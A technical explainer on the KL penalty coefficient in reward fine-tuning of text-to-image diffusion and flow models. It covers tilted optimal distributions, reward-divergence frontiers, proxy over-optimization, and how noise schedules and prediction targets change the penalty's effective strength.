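# Choosing the KL Coefficient and Comparing Reward–Divergence Curves in Image Generator Fine-Tuning

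## Reward fine-tuning of image generators and the KL penalty

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from large collections of captioned pictures to produce images that resemble their training data. Users also want images to match their prompts, but a model may draw three wolves when the prompt asks for four, or misspell the word on a sign. Reward fine-tuning is a second stage of training meant to reduce such failures. The developer picks an automatic score for images, the reward, and adjusts the pretrained generator (the base model) until its images score higher. Many methods also penalize movement away from the base model, because a generator trained on the score alone tends to drift towards images that score well but look bad. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of that penalty. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, counted more than 200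 papers since mid-2025 in a single branch of the field.

### From noise to image

Diffusion models and flow-matching models, the two closely related designs behind most of this work, both learn to undo noise. In the flow-matching version, training takes a clean image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The mixture is the clean image at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. (Large models use a compressed encoding of the image instead of its pixels, but this doesn't affect anything below.) A network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction from image to noise. Many images could have produced the same mixture, so its best prediction is their average velocity. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and goes from t = 1 to t = 0, evaluating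 the network at each step to find the direction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the 2.5-billion-parameter model used in most of the experiments below, uses 40 steps by default.

A deterministic sampler simply follows the predicted velocity. Mathematically it solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), and all its randomness sits in the starting noise, so the same seed and prompt always give the same image. A stochastic sampler solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE) instead: it adds fresh noise at every step. Noise alone would spoil the picture, so each step also carries a compensating correction. In the form that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use, one step of length Δt is

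$$x_{t-\Delta t}=x_t-\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon',\qquad \sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the fresh noise and the noise level *a* sets how much of it there is. Setting a = 0 gives back the ODE. With an accurate network and small enough steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of images, although the individual trajectories differ.

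The SDE makes it possible to compute how likely the model was to take each step, because the next state follows a Gaussian with known mean and variance given the current state. Several of the training methods below need this probability, which a deterministic step doesn't provide. The noise also gives the model more varied samples to learn from. In the text-rendering runs of Liu and colleagues, a noise level of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked best, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain. Too much noise damaged the images so badly that the reward fell to zero and training failed.

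### Rewards and over-optimization

Three rewards recur in this literature. GenEval gives the model prompts such as "a truck to the left of a refrigerator" and uses object detectors to check whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and place. The text-rendering reward, usually called OCR, uses optical character recognition to read the text in the image and compares it with the text in the prompt by edit distance. PickScore is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of images for the same prompt. The first two rewards range from 0 to 1. PickScore values for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium are around 22, and a gain of one or two points is large.

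All three are proxy rewards. The gold reward is the quality somebody wants, and it includes much that the proxies leave out. For example, a detector can give full marks to an image of four wolves even if they are blurry. Over-optimization, which most of the papers call "reward hacking", occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls.

Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on each reward with and without a KL penalty. They scored the resulting models on DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, using measures that training had not targeted. These included DeQA, in which a multimodal language model rates distortions and artefacts, and ImageReward, a learned model of human preference.

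| Training run | Score on the trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| OCR, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| OCR, with penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

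In the GenEval rows, both runs reach 0.95, but the run without the KL penalty loses about a third of the DeQA score. In the PickScore runs, removing the penalty made the images converge on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. This collapse is visible only in the sample images, because none of the quality metrics in the table measures diversity. Liu and colleagues suspect that those metrics held up because they overlap with what PickScore rewards.

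A second set of results on text rendering is harder to interpret. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, retrained two competing methods, AWM and DiffusionNFT, on the OCR reward. Accuracy rose to 0.97 and 0.96, while ImageReward on DrawBench fell from 0.82 for the base model to −0.85 and −0.97. But they sampled those two models without classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by combining the network's predictions with and without the prompt. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, measured the base model's ImageReward without guidance at −0.58. The fall from that score is much smaller, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent damage came from over-optimization.

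Liu and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, a better reward, by combining the task reward with several preference and quality scores. The resulting images were locally blurry and less diverse, so they switched to the KL penalty.

### KL divergence and the penalized objective

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a tuned model *p* and a base model *q*,

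$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times likelier an image is under the tuned model than under the base model, taken over images drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt leaves the style open, and the base model returns a photograph half the time and a painting half the time. After fine-tuning, it returns photographs 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the order matters. The penalty in the objective below puts the tuned model first. With this order, if the tuned model stops making paintings altogether, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but if it produces something the base model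 never produces, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore strictly discourages new kinds of images, but its effect on diversity is weaker because the penalty for dropping a style is finite and sometimes small.

The penalized objective sets this divergence against the reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[r(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}\big)$$

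averaged over prompts. Say that photographs earn a reward of 1 and paintings 0. With β = 1, the base model scores 0.50 on this objective, the 90% model 0.53 and the all-photograph model 0.31. With β = 0.1 the all-photograph model comes out ahead, at 0.93 against 0.86 for the 90% model. The exact optimum for a given β has a known form, the tilted distribution, in which each base probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

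### DPOK and the per-step penalty

The penalty entered image generation from language models, where developers already used it to keep a reward-trained model close to its pretrained version. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, carried it over to diffusion models and met an obstacle. They wanted the divergence between the final images of the two models, the endpoint KL. A diffusion model gives no usable formula for the probability of a final image, since every possible trajectory that ends in that image contributes to it. Single steps are easy, because each is a Gaussian. So Fan and colleagues penalized the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and proved that this sum can never be smaller than the quantity they were after:

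$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)$$

with every term conditioned on the prompt. The right-hand side is the path KL, the divergence between whole trajectories. The inequality runs this way because two models can take different routes to the same pictures, and the sum counts the difference in routes. Penalizing the sum does limit the change in the images, but it can also charge for changes that nobody would see.

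Fan and colleagues' objective puts a weight α on the reward and β on the penalty, so the KL coefficient as defined here is the ratio β/α. They tested the penalty directly on only one prompt, "A green colored rabbit", fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward and averaging scores over 50 images per model. With the penalty, the model reached both a high reward and a high aesthetic score. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. They also tried a related penalty in supervised fine-tuning, the squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and pretrained networks. This fixed some of the same faults but generally lowered the reward. Later methods used the same squared difference and called it a KL term.

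### Three families of training method

**Policy gradients over denoising steps.** DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023 at about the same time as DPOK, treats sampling as a chain of decisions: the noisy image is the situation, the next, slightly cleaner image is the action, and the reward arrives only at the end. Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, write its update as the gradient of

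$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\,\big(r(x_0,c)-b(c)\big)\Big]$$

where *c* is the prompt and *b* a baseline such as the average reward for that prompt. Every step on the way to a better-than-baseline image becomes more likely, and every step towards a worse one less likely. The reward can be any program that returns a number, but the sampler has to be stochastic, or the log-probabilities do not exist. Flow-GRPO brought this approach to flow models by means of the SDE above. It draws a group of images per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation; the result is called the advantage. To save time it collects training images with 10 steps instead of 40. DPOK and Flow-GRPO both add the penalty at each denoising step, as β times the divergence between the tuned and the frozen base model's Gaussians. The DDPO objective above has no such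 term.

**Backpropagation through the reward.** If the reward is a neural network, as PickScore is, one can differentiate it with respect to the image, backpropagate through the sampler, and update the generator's weights directly. DRaFT, by Kevin Clark and colleagues (2023), is the standard example. Zheng and colleagues call this family of methods highly effective but note two limits. The reward must be differentiable, which rules out object counts and edit distances. Backpropagating through many sampling steps also exhausts memory and makes gradients explode, so in practice only the low-noise steps are trained. The basic procedure doesn't compute probabilities, so a penalty has to be added to the loss as a separate term. A related method, Adjoint Matching, includes the penalty from the start. Bergmeister and colleagues explain that it treats fine-tuning as steering the base model's sampler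 and adds a quadratic penalty on the steering along the whole trajectory. For the SDE it uses, this penalty equals the path KL.

**Regression on the model's own scored images.** The newest family returns to the pretraining recipe. The model draws finished images with any sampler, a reward scores them, and training mixes them with fresh noise and fits the velocity network again, with the reward shaping the fit. No trajectory needs storing and no reward gradient is necessary. The three main methods differ in whether a penalty enters at all, and where:

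- AWM (Advantage Weighted Matching) multiplies the ordinary flow-matching loss by each image's advantage and adds a velocity anchor, β times the squared difference between the tuned and the reference network's predictions. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues the reference is a moving average of the model under training, not the fixed base model. Such an anchor restrains how fast the model changes and leaves the total distance open.
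- RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching) has no separate penalty term. The regression target is the base model's velocity plus a correction proportional to the reward, so the base model acts as an anchor inside the target. Bergmeister and colleagues scale the reward instead of the penalty: they multiply the normalized reward by 100 for GenEval and OCR and by 1000 for PickScore, which corresponds to β = 0.01 and 0.001. To keep the method cheap they drop one term of the exact solution. The result agrees with the penalized optimum to first order when the reward is small, which is thin assurance at multipliers of that size.
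- DiffusionNFT splits the images softly into good and bad and moves the network towards the first group and away from the second, starting from the slowly updated copy that generated them. The loss in its published algorithm contains no KL term. It does contain a β, but there 1/β is the length of the step away from that copy. The values of 1 and 0.1 that Zheng and colleagues report are not KL coefficients and do not belong in a comparison of them.

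## What the coefficient sets: a point on the curve of reward against divergence

Coefficients such as the 0.01 and 0.001 that Bergmeister and colleagues effectively used are hard to interpret on their own. They are easier to interpret once we know what model would optimize the penalized objective perfectly. For a single prompt, this ideal model has an exact formula, which we can use to calculate the reward it earns at each level of divergence.

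### The tilted distribution

The ideal model is the tilted distribution, written out here with its normalizer Z_β:

$$p_\beta(x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta}\big]$$

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(p_β(x)/p_base(x)) + β log Z_β. Putting that into the penalized objective for an arbitrary model *p*, and collecting the logarithms, leaves

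$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\beta\log Z_\beta-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is never positive and is zero only when *p* equals p_β, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. Any other model falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its divergence from the tilted distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves both results, using β for the inverse of the coefficient used here. In the earlier example with photographs and paintings, the optimum at β = 1 is 73% photographs and scores 0.62. The 90% model scored 0.53, and the 0.09 difference is its divergence from the 73% model.

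The formula is easier to read as a comparison between two images:

$$\frac{p_\beta(x)}{p_\beta(y)}=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}\;e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

So β is measured in the same units as the reward. If one image scores β more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e ≈ 2.7 times what it was under the base model. At β = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 multiplies that ratio by about 150. Images with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and an image that the base model never produces still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

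### The slope of the frontier

As β falls from a very large value, the tilted distribution moves steadily away from the base model, and its reward and endpoint KL trace out a curve called the reward–divergence frontier. No model can lie above this curve, because a model with more reward at the same KL would score higher on the KL-penalized objective than the tilted distribution, which already maximizes it.

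The slope takes only a few lines to find. Write λ for 1/β, R for the average reward of the tilted distribution and D for its divergence from the base model. Differentiating a tilted average with respect to λ gives the covariance between the averaged quantity and the reward, so R grows at the rate Var(r), the variance of the reward over the tilted model's images. The formula for p_β also gives D = λR − log Z_β. Since log Z_β grows at the rate R, two terms cancel and D grows at the rate λ Var(r). Dividing one rate by the other,

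$$\frac{dR}{dD}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}=\beta$$

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) derive both rates in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (they write λ as *t*). So at β = 0.1, the ideal model is at the point where a little more divergence adds reward at a rate of 0.1 per nat. Earlier nats added more because the curve was steeper there. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the total reward gained over the base model equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences, tuned to base and base to tuned.

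Since β falls along the curve, the slope falls too, and the frontier is concave. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a more general reason, which is that expected reward is linear in the distribution while KL is convex. If a coin flip decides which of two models draws each image, the mixture's expected reward is the average of the two models' rewards, and its KL is at most the average of theirs. The frontier therefore cannot fall below a straight line between two of its points.

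On a plot of reward against KL, models with the same value of the penalized objective lie on a straight line whose slope is the KL coefficient, β. Maximizing the objective raises this line until it just touches the frontier, so β sets the frontier's slope at the point of contact. The KL at that point also depends on the base model, the prompt and the spread of the reward.

### A Gaussian example, with a proxy that goes wrong

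Replace images by single numbers. Let the base model draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy reward be the number *x* itself. Tilting multiplies the density exp(−x²/2) by exp(x/β), and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and mean 1/β. Its reward is 1/β and its divergence from the base is 1/(2β²), so

$$R=\sqrt{2D}$$

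The slope of this curve is 1/√(2D), which equals β. Doubling the reward takes four times the divergence. Up to a constant, reward can grow no faster than the square root of divergence when the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves this bound and shows that it is looser for heavier tails.

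Now suppose the gold reward is x − 0.25x². Raising *x* improves an image up to a point and then makes it worse, much as with colour saturation. The average gold reward of a tuned model with mean *m* differs from the base model's by m − 0.25m².

| β | Proxy reward | Endpoint KL (nats) | Change in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +1.00 |
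| 0.33 | 3 | 4.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | −1.25 |

The gold reward peaks at β = 0.5, at a divergence of 2 nats. At β = 0.25 and 8 nats, it has fallen back to its starting value, although the proxy reward has doubled since the gold peak. The proxy curve has no kink or plateau to show where the gold reward starts to fall.

The correlation between the two rewards on the base model's samples doesn't reveal the turn either; here it is 0.94. What matters is the relation between the rewards on the tuned model's own samples. According to Choi and colleagues, the gold reward changes per nat at the rate

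$$\frac{dG}{dD}=\beta\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

where *g* is the gold reward, G its average, and both the covariance and the variance refer to the tilted distribution at the current β. The gold reward stops rising when, among the images the model now makes, a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher quality. In the example the covariance is 1 − m/2, which reaches zero at m = 2.

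Choi and colleagues also predict that, at small divergences, the gold gain is roughly A√D + BD. Both coefficients come from human ratings that can be collected before training. The formula happens to be exact in the Gaussian example, with A = √2 and B = −0.5. But they tested it on ratings of text and only up to 0.1 nats, and they treat a negative B as a sign that gains are starting to level off, so their results don't justify extrapolating to a peak at 2 nats.

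### A yes/no example

Many image rewards are closer to pass or fail. Suppose the reward is 1 when an image matches the prompt and 0 otherwise, and the base model succeeds 63% of the time. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). Going from 63% to 95% takes the odds from 1.7 to 19, a factor of about 11, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.41 in raw reward units. The divergence is

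$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.63}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.37}\approx 0.29\text{ nats}$$

This is the smallest endpoint KL at which a model can make that improvement. A model reaches it by leaving the relative probabilities among successful images, and among failures, unchanged. Any shift in style, background or lighting within either group increases the KL.

A perfect score requires little divergence. Dropping every failure and keeping the successes in their original proportions gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.63), or 0.46 nats, so the ideal frontier reaches its ceiling there. If a tuned model's endpoint KL were 5 nats, a perfect score would require less than a tenth of it.

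The two success rates are those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval before and after training by Liu and colleagues, but the calculation only illustrates the scale. GenEval's score is an average over 553 prompts in six categories (*RAISE*, 2026), and a base model may nearly always succeed on one prompt and nearly always fail on another. Suppose that half the prompts start at 99% and half at 27%, which also averages 63%. Reaching 95% overall then takes an average of about 0.45 nats per prompt, at β ≈ 0.31. Because KL is convex, an uneven start can never bring this average below 0.29 nats. The training reward also differs from the test score. Liu and colleagues gave partial credit, so an image with three wolves instead of four earned 0.75, and a correct object count earned part of the reward on position and colour prompts. They also rescaled rewards within each group of images, so their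 β is not in raw reward units and cannot be compared with the 0.41.

### What happens without a penalty

When β is zero, the only objective is to maximize the average reward, and any probability on a lower-scoring image lowers that average. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) states as a lemma that the optimal model always produces the highest-reward image for each prompt. The lemma assumes that the model can represent any distribution. If several images tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal.

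They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the proof doesn't depend on an error in the reward. A flawless gold reward with a single best image would lead to the same collapse. So the lemma concerns the loss of diversity, and over-optimization is a separate problem. The proof also explains why one proposed remedy failed. The DRaFT team had tried disabling random parts of the reward network during training, at rates above 95%, and the collapse still occurred. As Jena and colleagues point out, averaging over the random parts defines another fixed reward with its own maximum.

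Real networks can come close to producing a single image, though they don't reach that point. Jena and colleagues trained the larger model Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore without a penalty, then prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The base model had varied the pose and background from seed to seed, but the fine-tuned model produced much the same picture each time. They saw severe collapse even with LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights.

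Ties matter for rewards such as GenEval and text accuracy, where many images can earn full marks. Without a penalty, the objective scores a varied set of full-mark images the same as copies of a single one. Even a tiny penalty makes the varied set the ideal optimum, because tilting preserves the relative probabilities of images with equal rewards. As β approaches zero from above, the tilted distribution approaches the base model with all lower-scoring images removed. In theory, a very small coefficient therefore leads to a quite different model from no coefficient, though a training run may not last long enough for such a small penalty to have much effect.

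### Why trained models fall short of the curve

The frontier describes an ideal optimizer that can freely adjust the probability of each individual image. A real generator can't do this because it uses one set of weights for all prompts, so an update that improves counting on one prompt also changes the images for others.

Training also stops before the model reaches the tilted distribution, and this matters more when β is small. The objective falls short of its maximum by β times the model's divergence from the tilted distribution. At β = 0.001, a model 10 nats away loses only 0.01. Because this difference is so small, the learning rate and the number of steps largely determine where the model ends up.

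A third cause is that most methods penalize something other than endpoint KL. The path KL that Fan and colleagues introduced is an upper bound on endpoint KL. Bergmeister and colleagues prove that the two are equal at the optimum under their noise schedule, because the optimum changes how often each final image occurs but not the distribution of noisy states that lead to a given image. Their schedule adds enough noise to make the final image independent of the starting noise. In Flow-GRPO's formula, this is a noise level *a* of √2 ≈ 1.41, twice the 0.7 that worked best there. With less noise, the starting noise partly determines the image, and fine-tuning cannot change how often each starting noise occurs. Even a perfect optimizer of the path objective would then generally miss the tilted distribution.

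The velocity anchor is a looser substitute. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, note that it penalizes changes in the sampling process even if the distribution of final images stays the same. Weighting each time step correctly would turn the anchor into a path KL, but the regression methods use heuristic weights and evaluate it on freshly noised images. The anchor's coefficient is therefore not, in general, the slope of any reward–KL curve. The term that RAM drops adds to the discrepancy. The exact change in velocity is an average over all the intermediate tilts between the base model and the target, and RAM replaces this average with the value at the target end. This is exact for a Gaussian base with a linear reward, as in the worked example, but not for images in general.

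On language models, the total shortfall is large. For one safety task and one summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the ideal frontier from the base model alone, by drawing 10,000 responses per query and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). Drawing N responses and keeping the best came close to this frontier at every N they tried. The policy-gradient methods PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even in the best runs from an extensive hyperparameter search. Choi and colleagues found that real preference training produced about half the gain that the ideal tilt would give at the same KL. Flow-GRPO is adapted from GRPO, so a shortfall in image generators would not be surprising, but its size could be quite different.

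### Errors that the base model can already reach

The penalty strongly discourages images that the base model never makes, but it is much weaker against flawed images that the base model sometimes makes and the proxy scores highly. Suppose that 1% of the base model's images for a prompt have a flaw that raises their proxy reward to 1, while sound images get 0.5. The tilted distribution contains 1.6% flawed images at β = 1, 2.7% at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.05. Every finite β produces more flawed images than the base model does, and a larger β only makes the increase smaller.

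A flaw can take over completely without much divergence. If the base model makes a kind of image with probability *q*, the KL divergence of a model that makes only that kind can be as low as ln(1/q) nats, or 4.6 for q = 1%. The flaw appears in most images once β falls below roughly its reward advantage divided by ln(1/q). With a reward advantage of 0.5, that threshold is about 0.11 for a flaw found in one base-model image in a hundred, and 0.036 for a flaw found in one in a million. The second flaw is 10,000 times rarer, but its threshold is only about three times lower. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the general version, in which the loss of gold reward depends on the proxy's error through exp(error/β).

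The problem can be worse if the reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the proxy reward into the true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than exp(−cx) for every positive constant *c*. They prove that if the proxy reward over the base model's outputs is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, such models can approach zero KL and infinite proxy reward with no more utility than the base model.

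The construction makes extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose the base model exceeds a reward of *x* with probability 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. A tuned model that produces outputs with reward above 10,000 once in a thousand draws raises the average reward by about 15, with a divergence of about 0.02 nats. In the Gaussian example, the same gain would take more than 110 nats. Here the normalizer Z_β of the tilted distribution is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum whichever coefficient is chosen.

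The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together. They note that a bounded reward rules out the problem. GenEval and text accuracy are both bounded, with a maximum of 1. They also examined two language reward models. Scores on 16,000 chat model responses looked roughly normal, and a test of one reward model on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for adversarial inputs and let a model use the best one 1% of the time, reward rose by only 0.026 for 13 nats of KL.

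Light tails are reassuring only under a further condition. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as β goes to zero if error and utility are both light-tailed, utility is unbounded, the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, and the error is independent of the utility. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and the Gaussian example shows what can happen without it. Its error, 0.25x², is light-tailed but grows along with the proxy, and the gold reward still collapses. Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can cap the gain. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is noisy only for middling outputs, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out middling outputs with lucky noise, and the average quality of the selection levels off at one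 standard deviation above the mean instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the mean itself as the limit, but outputs at the top of the middling range need the least luck to pass a high bar.)

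## Why the same coefficient means different strengths in different systems

Liu and colleagues set the KL coefficient, β, to 0.004 for GenEval and text rendering and to 0.001 for PickScore. Passaro and colleagues report running RAM with β = 3 on GenEval and β = 5 on text rendering. But Bergmeister and colleagues, who introduced RAM, had effectively used 0.01 for both. All three groups fine-tuned the same model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on GenEval and text rendering. Most of the roughly thousandfold gap on these two rewards comes from different conventions about what β multiplies and how each method scales the reward next to it.

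### How the sampler's noise enters the penalty

In Flow-GRPO, the tuned model and the base model each define a Gaussian for the next state. The two Gaussians have the same variance, σ_t²Δt, and differ only in their means. Their KL divergence is therefore the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. Writing the means in terms of the two networks' velocities, Liu and colleagues get a formula that rearranges to

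$$D_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

Substituting their noise schedule, σ_t = a√(t/(1−t)), separates the noise level from the time:

$$D_t=\frac{\Delta t}{2}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1}{a}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

So the noise level multiplies the penalty by the same factor at every step. The last column below gives the β that weights a velocity difference as heavily as β = 0.004 does at a = 0.7.

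| Noise level *a* | (a/2 + 1/a)² | Equivalent β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.00013 |
| 0.4 | 7.29 | 0.0017 |
| 0.7 | 3.16 | 0.0040 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 0.0056 |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 2 | 0.0063 |
| 2.0 | 2.25 | 0.0056 |

The 1/a term arises because more noise widens the two Gaussians, so they overlap more and are harder to tell apart. The a/2 term comes from the correction that accompanies the noise. This correction also depends on the network's velocity, so with more noise, the same change in velocity shifts the mean further.

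Lowering the noise level a from 0.7 to 0.1 while keeping β fixed makes the penalty 32 times as strong. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow learning at a = 0.1 to poor exploration, but if those runs used the penalty with β fixed, the stronger pull toward the base model would also have slowed them.

As *a* approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. At zero, the steps are deterministic, and two steps with slightly different velocities land on different points. Gaussians of zero width at different points don't overlap, so the KL divergence between the trajectories is infinite, however similar the finished images look. Methods that collect their training images with an ODE sampler can't use this penalty, which is one reason AWM has a velocity anchor instead.

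The same noise parameter can also produce different penalties under different noise schedules. *Flow-Factory* (Ping, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a training library in which a single setting selects the schedule. The options include Flow-GRPO's schedule, one from a method called DanceGRPO that keeps σ_t constant, and one that makes σ_t depend on the sine of the noise parameter. If a user sets the parameter to 0.7 and switches from Flow-GRPO's schedule to the constant one, the penalty on a given velocity difference stays the same at t = 0.5. At t = 0.9, near the start of sampling, it becomes about six times as large, and at t = 0.1 it falls by about a quarter. Changing β can't undo this, because β scales the penalty at every step by the same factor.

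### The memoryless schedule

The factor is smallest at a = √2, which is also the noise level that Adjoint Matching uses. To see where this value comes from, think of noising as a gradual process that shrinks the image and keeps adding fresh noise. At time *t* the image must have shrunk to 1−t of its original size, and the accumulated noise must have variance t². The second condition fixes how fast noise has to enter. Bergmeister and colleagues give the rate as

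$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{2t}{1-t}$$

which is Flow-GRPO's schedule with a² = 2. By t = 1 nothing of the image is left. The sampler with this schedule is the same process run backwards, which is why its finished image is independent of the starting noise. Hence the name "memoryless".

Because of this reversal, the path KL under this schedule equals its lower bound, the endpoint KL. This holds for any two networks that predict the exact velocity for their own images, not only at the optimum. Sampling the same two networks at a = 0.7 produces the same images, but the path KL is 3.16/2 ≈ 1.58 times as large.

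A practical drawback of the schedule is that σ_t grows without limit as t approaches 1, from 1.4 halfway through sampling to 14 at t = 0.99. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this noise by steering a deterministic sampler, and they accept that the result is no longer exactly the tilted distribution. They penalize the size of the change in velocity, raised to a power *p* and divided by pλ, because a path KL would be infinite for a deterministic sampler.

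For p = 2 this is a velocity anchor, and λ corresponds to 1/β. That correspondence fails for p = 4 and p = 6, which the paper also uses. In its solution, the size of the best velocity change is proportional to λ^(1/(p−1)), so raising λ eightfold multiplies the change by 8 for p = 2, by 2 for p = 4 and by only about 1.5 for p = 6. A coefficient for one power has no fixed equivalent for another, because the conversion depends on how large the change already is.

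### What the penalty compares

Some networks predict the velocity, while others predict the noise in the mixture, the clean image, or the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy state. Guo and colleagues list the conversions between these predictions. Each conversion is linear for a given noisy state, so a difference in one prediction is a multiple of the difference in any other. With t = 0 as the clean image, the predicted image is x_t − t·v, so a penalty on the squared difference between predicted images is t² times the velocity anchor. The table shows the multiple of the velocity anchor for each choice of prediction at three values of t, along with the per-step KL of Flow-GRPO at a = 0.7 and Δt = 0.1.

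| Squared difference in | Multiple of the squared velocity difference | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean image | t² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Noise | (1−t)² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Score | ((1−t)/t)² | 0.012 | 1 | 81 |
| Mean of the next state | Δt²(1 + a²/2)² | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Per-step KL | (Δt/2)((1−t)/t)(a/2 + 1/a)² | 0.018 | 0.16 | 1.4 |

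A penalty on the mean of the next state puts the same relative weight on every step as a velocity anchor does, so a single factor of about 65 converts one coefficient into the other. The penalties in the remaining rows differ in how they weight the steps as well as in overall size. A penalty on clean images mainly restrains the early steps, which settle the composition, while the KL mainly restrains the late ones, which fill in detail. Two runs with the same average penalty could therefore keep different features of the base model.

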